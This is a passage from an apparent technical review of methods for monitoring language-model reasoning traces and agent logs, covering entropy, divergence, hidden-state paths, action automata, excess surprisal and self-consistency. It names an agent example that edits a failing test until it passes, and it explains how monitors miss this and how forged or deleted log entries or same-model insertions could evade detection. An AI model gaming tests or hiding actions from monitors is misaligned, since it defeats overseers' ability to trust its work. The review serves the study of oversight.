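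The evidence is thin, however. Only two of the 14 traces with a late peak were right, and three more correct answers would have brought that group to 36%, level with the middle one. The early peaks may also have a simpler explanation. Entropy is often high at the start because a solution can open in many ways ("First, we", "Let's", "To find"), so an early peak may only mean that nothing later was more uncertain and the model had nothing to recover from. Another drawback for live monitoring is that the peak's relative position can't be computed until the trace ends.

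On ReClor, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, the small Llama model's correct traces almost always had higher instability scores than its wrong ones, the reverse of the expected pattern (AUROC 0.054). Chen and colleagues attribute this to errors that the model made with little sign of instability. But the model got only eight of 300 questions right (2.7%), when guessing among four options would get about 25%. The researchers marked answers by matching the first line of the output against the reference, so many of the "errors" were probably formatting failures. The reversal is a good reason to check the direction of a score on every new task, but it is weak evidence about logical reasoning.

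### Averaging over a whole step

Distributions saturate less if they cover a longer stretch of text, because two paragraphs of algebra have many tokens in common. Freja, Catak and colleagues (2026), in *EvalQReason*, average the next-token distributions over each numbered step. If step $i$ contains $T_i$ tokens, its distribution is

$$\bar p_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} p_{i,t}$$

Consecutive-step divergence compares $\bar p_i$ with $\bar p_{i+1}$. Step-to-final divergence compares $\bar p_i$ with the distribution of the last step, to measure whether the reasoning is converging. Each comparison uses five measures: the KL and Jensen-Shannon divergences, the Hellinger distance (which compares the square roots of the probabilities), the cosine similarity and the difference in entropy. The experiments tested models with 7 billion parameters on 240 problems from past AIME competitions, on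 MATH-500, and on 1,243 medical exam questions from MedQA.

KL divergence between consecutive steps separated correct traces from incorrect ones most clearly. On the easiest AIME problems, it was about 4 to 6 nats in Qwen2.5's correct traces and 6 to 10 in its incorrect ones. Step-to-final divergence was less useful in the MATH-500 plots, where it declined in much the same way in both groups, since a model can converge just as steadily on a wrong answer.

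KL values this large depend heavily on the constant, one ten-millionth, that Freja and colleagues add to every probability to avoid dividing by zero. A token that makes up 5% of one step and is absent from the next contributes 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.0000001), or about 0.66 nats. Three such tokens add about 2 nats, roughly the gap between correct and incorrect traces. The score may therefore mostly measure how much the symbols and numbers change from one step to the next.

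Averaging also discards the order of the tokens. If a model writes "7 − 3" in one trace and "3 − 7" in another, with full certainty each time, the two averages are identical, although one of the expressions may be a sign error. A single uncertain token has little effect on the average, since it has a weight of 2% in a 50-token step.

Averaging the token distributions within a step also makes varied wording look like uncertainty. If a model gives "x" a probability of 1 at one position and "y" a probability of 1 at the next, the average gives each a probability of one half. Its entropy is 0.69 nats, the same as if the model had given each token a probability of one half at both positions. Freja and colleagues treat a rise in this entropy as a loss of confidence, but more varied wording would also raise it.

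### What a trained classifier adds

The AUROCs in *EvalQReason* come from classifiers that Freja and colleagues trained on traces labelled right or wrong. The classical classifiers (logistic regression, support vector machines and boosted decision trees) used about 20 summary features per trace, such as the mean, slope and largest jump of each measure, and the best reached 0.82. Neural networks given the measures step by step reached 0.90 on MATH-500 and 0.97 on AIME, which is the headline result.

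The AUROC of 0.97 is based on very few traces. The accuracy, F1 score and balanced accuracy reported with it are consistent with a test set of 24 traces, three of them correct. Such a set has 63 pairs of a correct and an incorrect trace, and an AUROC of 0.97 means the network ranked 61 of them in the right order. If it had ranked one of the three correct traces last instead of first, the AUROC would have dropped by 0.33. The MATH-500 result is more credible, although its test set cannot have been large either.

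On the medical questions, all the classifiers scored between 0.55 and 0.68. Freja and colleagues suggest that diagnostic reasoning is less visible in step-level distributions. The prompt may also have contributed, because it required the models to give reasons for eliminating the wrong options. The vocabulary then changes from option to option in both good and bad answers.

It is unclear how much of the performance comes from the divergences. Freja and colleagues give no AUROC for any single divergence without training, and a trained classifier can combine weak measures and learn which direction of change is a bad sign in a particular dataset. A network that reads one entry per step can also use the number of steps, which is informative by itself. Qwen2.5 answered 60% of MATH-500 problems correctly when it used at most six steps and 31% when it used eleven or more. A classifier given only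 the step count would have been a useful comparison. Freja and colleagues present the method as needing no training labels, which is true of the divergences but not of the classifiers that produce their results.

None of these experiments tests for misconduct. An agent changes the subject when it begins to obey a planted instruction, which could well raise the divergence between steps, but it also changes the subject when it moves from one legitimate task to the next. Freja and colleagues leave adversarial inputs to future work.

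### Shifts in the expected answer

Another way to avoid the saturation problem is to compare distributions over final answers. At the end of each step, a program samples several short completions and records the answer each one gives. Every distribution is then over answers to the same question, so a shift from one step to the next is a real change in which answers the reasoning is likely to reach. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) finds that the answer distributions of traces with similar entropy profiles can change in quite different ways. For example, one trace might favour the same answer throughout while another switches between two, even though both have the same entropy at every step.

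In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, Cochran (2026) tested an earlier claim by Zhao that a trace is more reliable if the entropy of its sampled answers never rises from one step to the next. Cochran preregistered the analysis and ran four open-weight models on all of GSM8K and MATH-500, with five completions per step. The claim held for the main model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose traces without a rise were correct more often than those with one, by 9.6 percentage points on GSM8K and 27.5 on MATH-500.

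However, the entropy at the last step alone had a higher AUROC than the no-rise rule in all eight combinations of model and dataset. The comparison somewhat favored the final entropy, because a yes-or-no rule ranks traces only coarsely, and because Cochran judged correctness by the majority answer among the same five completions used to compute the final entropy. The rule has a bigger practical problem with reasoning models. On a distilled DeepSeek model, only about one trace in a hundred had no rise, so an alarm on every rise would flag nearly every trace.

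### Movement in hidden-state space

A monitor with access to the network's hidden states can compare those instead. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, each layer produces 4,096 numbers per token, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. A trace is then a path from point to point. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) recorded the point just before each new step on GSM8K problems and measured the distances between these points in the last layer.

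| Movement | Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 to step 2 | 170.1 | 169.8 |
| Second-last step to last step | 79.9 | 75.7 |
| Last step to final answer | 115.0 | 101.6 |

The paths of correct and wrong solutions start out alike and diverge late, and the wrong solutions move less. If instability were a sign of error, they would move more. An alarm set to catch unusually large movements would therefore tend to flag correct solutions. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, also found that hidden states moved more from token to token in correct traces, mainly near the end. The difference was small in models without reasoning training and in subjects such as history and law.

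Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on late-step features. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 in its best layer, or 0.85 averaged over three training runs. The number of steps alone gave 0.65, and features of the output probabilities, including entropy, gave 0.77, so hidden states hold information that length and entropy miss. The repeated runs give little support for the paper's claim that the path matters as well as the endpoint. In those runs, the state just before the answer, with no information about movement, scored 0.859, against 0.853 for the features that included the last movement.

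Other studies find the signal much earlier. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on only the hidden state after the first step. It reached 0.79 on 89 traces, compared with 0.80 for the state at the end of the trace. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.88 for three model sizes, using the shape of the path over the first fifth of the response. As with early entropy, these classifiers may mainly be recognising hard questions. That would not resolve the disagreement, because Sun and colleagues also trained a classifier on the states of the first two steps and got only 0.61.

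Their late signal was also fragile. The score of the classifier trained on GSM8K fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on MATH-500 and to 0.64 on MMLU. It fell furthest, to 0.60, on GSM8K itself when the prompt no longer asked for numbered steps, so changing only the prompt would remove most of the signal.

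## Observed steps compared with predicted steps

Sound reasoning changes from one step to the next, so a change is a warning only if it differs from what could reasonably be predicted. The monitor therefore needs a predictor, which may be a language model, a table of frequencies or a network trained on past traces. Before each step, the predictor assigns a probability to every possible next step. The monitor then computes a score for how poorly the actual step fits the prediction.

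### Why a single step gives a surprisal

KL divergence looks like the obvious score, but it compares two distributions and the monitor sees only one step. With a single observed step $x$, the most the monitor can do is treat the observation as a distribution $\delta_x$ that gives $x$ a probability of 1. Every other term of the sum is then zero:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\delta_x \,\|\, q) = 1 \cdot \ln\frac{1}{q(x)} = -\ln q(x)$$

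This is the surprisal of $x$ under the predictor $q$. It is the same whether the writer was certain of the step or chose it from fifty candidates.

Comparing whole distributions requires the writing model's distribution as well as the predictor's. For tokens, the writing model's full logits are enough, provided that the predictor uses the same vocabulary. Longer steps, such as sentences or actions, have too many possibilities to list, so the monitor has to sample the same step many times and group the samples, or classify each step as one of a few types.

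Averaging over many positions also helps. If tokens follow $p$ and the monitor scores them with $q$, the average surprisal approaches

$$\mathbb{E}_p[-\ln q(x)] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

For the two models that swap the probabilities of "add" and "count", this gives 0.80 + 1.17 = 1.97 nats. Average surprisal therefore includes both the writer's uncertainty and the mismatch between writer and predictor, and only the mismatch is evidence of an anomaly.

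### The excess-surprisal test

The easiest predictor to obtain is the model that wrote the trace. In that case $p$ and $q$ are the same, the divergence is zero, and average surprisal equals average entropy. High surprisal alone then means only that the model had many open choices, which entropy already measures, so the informative signal is how much surprisal exceeds entropy.

Let $s_t$ be the surprisal of the token at position $t$, and $H_t$ the entropy there. The variance of the surprisal is

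$$V_t = \sum_i p_t(i)\,\big(\ln p_t(i)\big)^2 - H_t^2$$

If the program really drew the token from $p_t$, the difference $s_t - H_t$ has a mean of zero whatever text came before. The differences at separate positions are therefore uncorrelated, even though later tokens depend on earlier ones, and their variances add up. Dividing the total excess by its standard deviation gives a test statistic:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t V_t}}$$

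Suppose a passage has 100 tokens, and at each position the model chose among "add", "multiply" and "count" with the usual probabilities. The entropy is 0.802 nats per token and the standard deviation of the surprisal is 0.703. If the observed surprisal averages 1.10, the excess is 0.298. The standard error of the mean is 0.703 divided by the square root of 100, or 0.0703, so $z$ is about 4.2. Roughly one untouched passage in 30,000 would reach that value by chance. (A normal curve gives one in 90,000, but surprisals have a long upper tail.)

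A large excess suggests that the model did not write some of the text. Somebody may have edited the model's reasoning or inserted text into it. The cause can also be harmless, such as a monitor that scores the trace with a different version of the model. The sum must exclude web pages and tool outputs, because the model reads them but does not sample them.

A small edit can be hard to detect in a long trace. If someone changes a digit to one that the model gave a probability of one in a million, that token has a surprisal of 13.8 nats. With the variance used above, this raises $z$ by only 0.28 over 5,000 tokens, but by 6.2 over a window of ten tokens. The monitor should therefore test short windows as well, although each extra window adds another chance of a false alarm.

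The test gives little evidence of whether an attacker has manipulated the model. When a model follows an instruction hidden in a web page, it still samples every word of its reply from its own distribution, conditioned on a context that includes the instruction, so the excess stays near zero. An attacker who can edit the trace could also have the same model write the insertion, which would keep the excess small. The studies discussed below use other predictors, so they do not measure how well excess surprisal detects tampering.

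### Temperature and greedy decoding

The derivation assumes that $p_t$ is the distribution from which the program drew the token. If the program sampled at a temperature other than 1 but the monitor uses probabilities at temperature 1, untouched text can fail the test. The table continues the 100-token example.

| How the program chose tokens | Expected mean surprisal | Expected $z$ |
|---|---|---|
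| Temperature 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Temperature 2 | 1.09 | +4.1 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.49 | −4.5 |
| Greedy decoding | 0.36 | −6.3 |

Untampered text sampled at a temperature of 2 produces almost the same alarm as the suspicious passage. A low temperature lowers $z$ and can hide an insertion. At 0.5, inserted text would have to contribute 32 nats of extra surprisal just to bring $z$ back to zero.

The remedy is to compute surprisal and entropy after applying the temperature and top-p settings. Greedy decoding leaves only one possible token at each step, so the entropy is zero and the test only checks that every token was the most probable one. A single exception may mean the text was edited, but small rounding differences between machines can also cause one when the top two tokens are nearly tied. Outsiders can rarely do this for hosted models, because providers often withhold log-probabilities.

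### Automata built from agent traces

A predictor trained on earlier traces needs no access to the writing model's probabilities. It is easiest to build for agents, whose actions fall into a small number of types. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, reduce each message in an agent's log to an activity, such as "search", "edit" or the name of a tool. Their twelve datasets have between 6 and 42 activities each. The automaton has one state for each activity, plus a starting state, and its arrows record which activities followed which in past runs. The probability of activity $a$ in state $q$ is

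$$\hat P(a \mid q) = \frac{C(q,a) + 1}{C(q) + |\mathcal{A}|}$$

where $C(q,a)$ counts how often $a$ followed $q$, $C(q)$ is the total for that state, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of activities. The added 1 keeps unseen transitions from having a probability of zero. Suppose there are 24 activities and the past runs left a state 976 times. A transition seen 499 times has a probability of 0.5 and a surprisal of 1 bit, while one never seen has a probability of 0.001 and a surprisal of about 10 bits. A run's score is the mean surprisal of its transitions.

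Each state records only the latest activity, so the automaton is effectively a table of which activity tends to follow which. It predicts agents' next activity quite well. On SWE-agent, a collection of 2,000 coding runs, its average surprisal was 1.07 bits, compared with 2.85 bits for a predictor that uses only how common each activity is.

Predicting actions well did little to help detect failure. Transition surprisal alone had an AUROC of 0.452 on SWE-agent, slightly worse than chance, and 0.719 on SWE-smith, a smaller set of 500 coding runs. Loops probably explain much of the poor result on SWE-agent, where failed runs returned to an earlier state about 55 times on average, compared with 25 for successful ones. An agent stuck in a loop of editing and testing repeats some of the most common transitions in the data, so its surprisal is low. Cho and colleagues also build their automata from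 both failed and successful runs, and 84% of the SWE-agent runs failed, so failure is normal in that dataset.

One improvement is to build two predictors, one from successful runs and one from failed runs, and score a new run by how much better the failure predictor fits it. This requires labelled failures. Subtracting one surprisal from the other removes the unpredictability that both kinds of run share, much as subtracting entropy does in the excess test. The method raised the AUROC to 0.626 on SWE-agent but made no real difference on SWE-smith (0.711).

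Scores that used more than transitions did better. A combined anomaly score, which adds impossible transitions, unusual amounts of time in each state, unusual endings, repetition and length, reached 0.747 on SWE-agent and 0.653 on SWE-smith. A score computed from only the last ten transitions reached 0.825 on SWE-agent but 0.590 on SWE-smith. Those ten transitions include the run's ending, and reaching the "submit" action was the strongest sign of success on SWE-agent. Part of the 0.825 may therefore come from the ending, which is easy to see in the log without a score.

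The automata are better at detecting altered logs. When Cho and colleagues replaced 10% of the actions at random, the share of steps that the automaton could replay separated altered logs from clean ones with an AUROC of at least 0.917. Changing a single action broke a normal transition in 77% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset, but deleting one did so in only 61% to 98%. This gap is worrying because someone covering up an action would want to delete it. Random changes are also easier to detect than careful ones, and a forged log that uses only familiar pairs of actions would go undetected.

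In one experiment, a classifier trained on features of each state, including message lengths and error rates, reached an AUROC of 0.894 on ATBench, a set of 1,000 agent runs that its creators labelled safe or unsafe. A simpler classifier that used only the length of the run and the variety of its actions reached 0.555. This suggests that unsafe runs can have a recognisable structure. However, the classifier learned from labelled unsafe runs, so the result does not show that unsafe behaviour stands out against a model of normal behaviour.

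Cho and colleagues also simulated a monitor that raises an alarm when a run repeats itself too much and visits too few distinct states. On SWE-agent, it detected 95.5% of failures, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct. Since 84.3% of all runs failed, these figures imply that it also flagged about 84% of the successful runs. A stricter limit on repetition detected 38.9% of failures with 95.6% of alarms correct, which implies that it flagged roughly 10% of the successful runs. Even the stricter rule would not carry over to every task, because on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, successful runs contained more loops than failed ones.

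### Reconstruction error and outlier detection

Leaving failures out of the reference avoids the problem of treating them as normal. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, trained a small network on about 80 successful runs from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for agents that use tools. For each step, they average the hidden states in the last layer of a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and compress the result to 64 numbers. A run is then a path through a 64-dimensional space, and the network learns to reproduce the paths of successful runs. The anomaly score of step $t$ is the squared distance between its actual position $h_t$ and the network's reproduction $\hat h_t$:

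$$e_t = \lVert h_t - \hat h_t \rVert^2$$

This is a reconstruction error, not strictly a prediction error, because the network receives the whole path, including the step it is scoring. The score is high when the step belongs to a kind of path the network never learned to reproduce. Yeh and colleagues also tried a network that predicts each step from earlier steps alone, and it did worse. Their preferred method is harder to use for live monitoring because it expresses each step's position as a fraction of the run's total length, which is unknown until the run ends.

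The experiments tested whether the score could locate faulty steps within runs known to have failed. The AUROC here measures how well the score separates faulty steps from sound steps in the same run.

| Method, on 88 failed MCP-Atlas runs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, asked to name the faulty steps | 0.515 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.569 |
| Isolation forest | 0.589 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.629 |

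The one-class support vector machine and the isolation forest are standard outlier detectors. The first draws a boundary around the normal points. The second counts the random cuts needed to separate a point from the rest, and fewer cuts indicate a likelier outlier. Both score each step's hidden state separately, without modeling the order of the steps. Modeling the order seems to help only a little here, perhaps because a hidden state already reflects the text before it.

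On Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, the reconstruction error reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.584 for GPT-5. This is surprisingly good for a network trained on single agents doing other tasks. Removing the component that damps unfamiliar movements in the path lowered the AUROC by 0.172.

These figures do not show how well the score would work as an alarm, because a monitor must first detect whether a run has gone wrong, and ranking the steps of a failed run does not test that. When the threshold was set so that one in five steps in successful runs exceeded it, the method found 48% of the faulty steps, and 44% of the steps it flagged were faulty.

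### Patterns of sentence roles

A monitor that sees only the text can still compare how a trace is organised with how the same model's correct traces are organised. Sourav and Balwani (2026) tested this in *The Tell-Tale Trace* on Boolean satisfiability problems, in which a model must decide whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a set of logical clauses. A solver program supplies the correct answer.

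Sourav and Balwani use text-matching rules to label each sentence as planning, assignment, verification, backtracking, finalisation or other. They compute features from the sequence of labels, such as the share of sentences in each role, how often the trace returns to a recent pattern, and when it starts to state its answer. They then set an alarm threshold for each model using its correct traces on half of the problems, and test it on the other half.

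| Model | Wrong traces flagged before the answer | Median warning, in sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 80.2% | 23 |
| OLMo2-13B | 78.2% | 17.5 |
| Llama3-70B | 35.7% | 0 |

The strong results in the first two rows are hard to judge because Sourav and Balwani give no false alarm rates. A monitor that flagged every trace at its first sentence would catch 100% of the wrong ones. Their monitor may have raised many false alarms, since the score separated wrong traces from correct ones only near the end. Llama3-8B's wrong traces averaged about 40 sentences, so a warning 23 sentences before the answer typically came in the first half, where the score did little better than chance.

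The features are also less stable than the headline pattern suggests. Sourav and Balwani describe a "premature verification collapse", in which a failing trace settles into repetitive checking and answers too soon. Their evidence comes mostly from comparing wrong traces by Llama3-8B with correct traces by Qwen3-14B, a different and wordier model. When they compared Llama3-8B's wrong traces with its own correct ones, the wrong traces contained slightly less verification (60% of sentences against 63%). This second comparison is the relevant one for a monitor that uses a model's own correct traces as its reference. Only backtracking was more common in wrong traces for all three models tested. Llama3-8B's wrong traces contained about 1.6 backtracking sentences each, against about 0.8 in its correct traces.

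The roles were more informative for problems in which no assignment satisfies the clauses. To solve such a problem, a model has to show that every case leads to a contradiction, but the Llama and OLMo models often searched for a satisfying assignment and claimed to have found one. Features of the whole trace separated these errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.91, even after Sourav and Balwani removed all features related to the answer. When they used only the sentences before the answer, the AUROCs fell to between 0.51 and 0.57. The pattern can therefore help explain such an error afterwards, but it gives almost no warning of one before the model answers.

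### Uncertainty relative to the evidence

An agent that searches the web has good reason to be uncertain when its sources disagree. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience*, therefore predict how uncertain the agent should be from the documents it has retrieved. They group the documents by meaning and compute the entropy over the groups, which they call searching entropy ($SE$). Reasoning entropy ($RE$) is the average token entropy of the agent's reasoning at that step. They fit a straight line to steps from successful runs and score each new step by its distance from the line:

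$$\epsilon_t = RE_t - (a \cdot SE_t + b)$$

The monitor flags the step if the residual $\epsilon_t$ is far from zero in either direction, measured in standard deviations of the residuals from successful runs.

Suppose the fitted line has $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.4$. If all the documents agree, the searching entropy is zero and the expected reasoning entropy is 0.4 nats. An observed value of 0.9 gives a residual of +0.5, which may mean that the agent is failing to use clear evidence. If the documents divide evenly into three groups, the searching entropy is 1.10 and the expected reasoning entropy rises to 0.73. An observed value of 0.3 then gives a residual of −0.43, which suggests that the agent may have settled on one account and ignored the others.

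A negative residual can expose unjustified confidence, which an ordinary entropy alarm would register as a good sign. It might also help detect when a planted web page has misled an agent. If one false page appears among several accurate ones, the searching entropy rises, and an agent that confidently follows the false page would have a negative residual. However, the residual looks normal if the attacker controls all the retrieved pages, because the pages then agree with each other.

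Sun and colleagues report that their complete system improves performance on search tasks. The system also includes a slower monitor that consults a memory of past runs and suggests corrections, so the improvement does not measure how well the residual detects failures.

### CENTRY

Banerjee and Raju's CENTRY framework for deployed AI systems repeatedly predicts the system's next interaction with its environment, measures the surprise when the interaction occurs, infers which hidden causes could explain the surprise, and updates its own model. The hidden causes are risk levels for the system's datasets, hardware and models. These levels change slowly, while a separate, faster part of CENTRY's model tracks ordinary variation in behaviour.

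CENTRY is a theoretical proposal. Its guarantees, including bounds on false alarms and detection delay, hold under stated assumptions, and Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behaviour alone may not identify which component caused a problem. Unlike a fixed reference, a predictor that learns continually may also adapt to behaviour that worsens slowly enough, so that its prediction errors no longer reveal the decline.

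### Novel solutions and routine harm

A coding agent might fix a bug in an unusual but correct way. In all its earlier runs it edited the faulty code, but this time it searches the project's history and restores an older version. "Restore" never followed "search" in the earlier runs, so the automaton assigns about 10 bits of surprisal to that transition, and the reconstruction error may rise as well. The excess-surprisal test would probably not flag the run, because the model sampled the solution itself. Even if the first word of the new approach had a probability of 0.01, it would add only 0.5 to $z$ over 100 tokens.

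Most of a model's reasoning on a task can be wrong. On unsatisfiable problems, Llama3-70B gave the right answer only 16% of the time and falsely claimed to have found a solution in 80% of its completed answers. A correct proof would look anomalous compared with a reference built from all its traces. Sourav and Balwani avoid this by using only correct traces to set their thresholds, which requires knowing which traces are correct.

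The agent in the earlier example edits a failing test until it passes. For the SWE-agent data, Cho and colleagues sort 175 raw commands into seven categories, and changing a test falls into the same "edit" category as changing the program. An honest run and a dishonest one can therefore both appear as search, edit, execute, submit, with the same surprisal. Reconstruction error might distinguish them, since hidden states reflect what the agent edited, but it also fails if runs with edited tests were included in its training data as successes. The excess-surprisal test misses the edit too, because the model wrote every word of the trace. The learned predictors would treat the edited test as abnormal only if someone first recognised such runs and removed them from the reference.

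## Agreement between independently sampled reasoning paths

A monitor that can sample the same question several times can compare the model's answers with each other, so it doesn't need a collection of past runs that someone has checked for soundness, as a learned predictor does. An answer is more likely to be right if all ten attempts reach it than if the attempts end in six different answers. The comparison requires no log-probabilities, so it works with hosted models that don't provide them, but ten samples take about ten times as much compute as one.

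### From voting to confidence

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced majority voting over sampled reasoning paths, called self-consistency, to raise accuracy. In one example, the model had to work out how far Henry cycled between two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Greedy decoding gave 40. One sampled path subtracted 20 and 15 from 60, another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, and both reached the right answer, 25.

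With 40 paths per question, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues also noticed that accuracy was higher when more of the paths agreed with the winning answer, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign of uncertainty. Later researchers turned this into a confidence score, which *Mirror-Consistency* (2024) describes as the most common one based on repeated samples. If $a_i$ is the answer of path $i$ and $\hat a$ is the most common answer, the agreement rate is

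$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}(a_i = \hat a)$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. A monitor can use $1 - A$ as its anomaly score.

Monitoring places a stricter requirement on agreement than voting does, because a monitor compares agreement rates across questions. A rate of 70% has to mean roughly the same thing for each question, whereas voting only requires the right answer to be the most common one for a given question.

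### Sampling error

Let $p$ be the share of paths that would end in a given answer if the program could sample without limit. An estimate of $p$ from $n$ independent samples has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If 7 of 10 sampled paths agree, the standard error of the agreement rate is about 0.14, so the true rate could easily be 0.55 or 0.85. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples.

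The formula wrongly gives an error of zero when all ten paths agree. A better method is to find which true shares could plausibly produce ten matches. If the true share is $p$, the probability of ten matches is $p^{10}$, which falls below 5% only when $p$ is less than 0.74. Ten out of ten is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true share as low as 0.74. Forty out of forty raises that limit to 0.93.

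The agreement rate is also biased upwards, because the program picks the winning answer after seeing the votes. A model that gives two answers equally often will average 62% agreement over ten samples, although the true share of each answer is 50%. The rate also depends on temperature. Greedy decoding would normally produce ten copies of the same trace and 100% agreement on every question.

More samples reduce only part of the error. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, measure the squared gap between an answer's estimated share and its correctness, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected gap splits into two parts:

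$$\underbrace{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}_{\text{sampling part}} + \underbrace{(p - \text{correctness})^2}_{\text{model part}}$$

Suppose a wrong answer has a true share of 0.7. With ten samples, the sampling part is 0.021 and the model part is 0.49. With forty samples, the sampling part falls to 0.005 and the model part stays at 0.49, so the thirty extra samples reduce the total by only about 3%.

The model part can be large even when the model is not overconfident. If answers with a true share of 0.7 are right exactly 70% of the time, the model part still averages 0.21, because each answer is scored as 1 (right) or 0 (wrong) and 0.7 differs from both. Zhou and colleagues also estimate each answer's share by adding up the probabilities of the distinct paths that lead to it. This shrinks the sampling part faster, but it requires log-probabilities and leaves the model part unchanged.

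### Testing the three premises

The argument from agreement to correctness has three premises: correct paths converge on one answer, wrong paths scatter, and the samples are independent.

The first premise is almost true by definition if a question has one right answer and the program recognises that 0.5 and 1/2 are the same. But it does not guarantee enough correct paths to win the vote. Suppose each path has a 40% chance of reaching the right answer and a 60% chance of reaching one particular wrong answer. A vote over 64 paths is then right only about 5% of the time, compared with 40% for a single path. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out that more samples only reinforce the wrong vote in such cases. The right answer would have won easily if the wrong paths had scattered over many answers, so the vote's accuracy depends heavily on the second premise.

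Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested that premise on Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Users can switch reasoning on or off in these models without changing the weights, so the comparison isolates the effect of writing a reasoning trace. Althoubi sampled eight answers per problem and calculated the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem match:

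$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong samples and $n_a$ the number that gave the wrong answer $a$. If five samples are wrong and three of them give 14 while the others give 16 and 20, the probability is 6/20, or 0.3. The table shows the averages for the smaller model.

| Problems | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| AIME (competition maths) | 0.26 | 0.14 |
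| AMC (competition maths) | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| GPQA-Diamond (four options) | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Wrong paths reach fairly varied answers on the competition problems but often reach the same answer on multiple-choice questions. If wrong answers were spread evenly over GPQA's three wrong options, two of them would match with a probability of only 0.33. Reasoning made matching errors more likely on all five problem sets and for both model sizes. When Althoubi kept only problems that both modes got wrong at least twice, reasoning still had the higher rate of matching errors in all nine comparisons with enough data, so the increase is not simply due to the reasoning mode failing on different, harder problems.

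Voting suffered less than these figures suggest. On MATH-500, it captured about a quarter of the available improvement for models with and without reasoning, and no way of weighting the votes by confidence reliably beat the plain vote. Reasoning also leaves fewer problems on which wrong answers can win the vote. With the same model weights, reasoning reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right from 37% to 14% on average.

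Matching errors are a bigger problem for monitoring than for voting. If all eight sampled answers are wrong, the vote fails whether or not they match. A monitor would raise an alarm only if the answers differed, because matching answers look correct.

The third premise is true in the narrow statistical sense, since the program draws each path without reference to the others. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the agreement on wrong majority answers would arise from independent draws alone. For each question, they used some runs to estimate how often a model gave each answer, simulated independent votes with those frequencies, and compared the result with a held-out run. The simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement in five open-weight models.

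It reproduced less in data from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, between 81% and 93% on GPQA-Diamond and between 59% and 78% on AIME. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected these data from 53 participants in a graduate course. The participants wrote their own prompts, so the models' answer frequencies probably differed from one run to the next. A simulation that allowed for such differences more than accounted for the gap.

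Reasoning paths sampled independently from a model can still share a bias. If the model's probabilities favour the same wrong answer each time, independent samples will repeatedly return it.

One possible remedy is to sample from different models. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) traces this idea to the observation that different models often make different mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), however, when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A vote can score lower than the best model because most of the voters are weaker, so the 87% is more direct evidence of shared mistakes.

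### Frequency is not probability of correctness

An agreement rate of 80% means that a model gave the same answer in 80% of its samples, which may differ from the probability that the answer is right. Ding compared the two using 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. The table shows results for GPQA-Diamond.

| Model and prompt | Results with at least 80% agreement | Share of those that were wrong |
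|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, plain prompt | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, plain prompt | 59% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, asked to reason step by step | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | 77% | 48% |

An operator can calibrate the agreement score on labelled data. Suppose that 300 labelled questions have agreement rates of at least 80%, and the majority answer is wrong on 84 of them. The monitor can then report a 72% chance of a correct answer whenever agreement is that high. This works as long as the model, prompt, temperature and kind of question stay the same. In Ding's data, changing only the prompt for GPT-4.1 mini moved the error rate from 39% to 28%, so even a new prompt requires recalibration.

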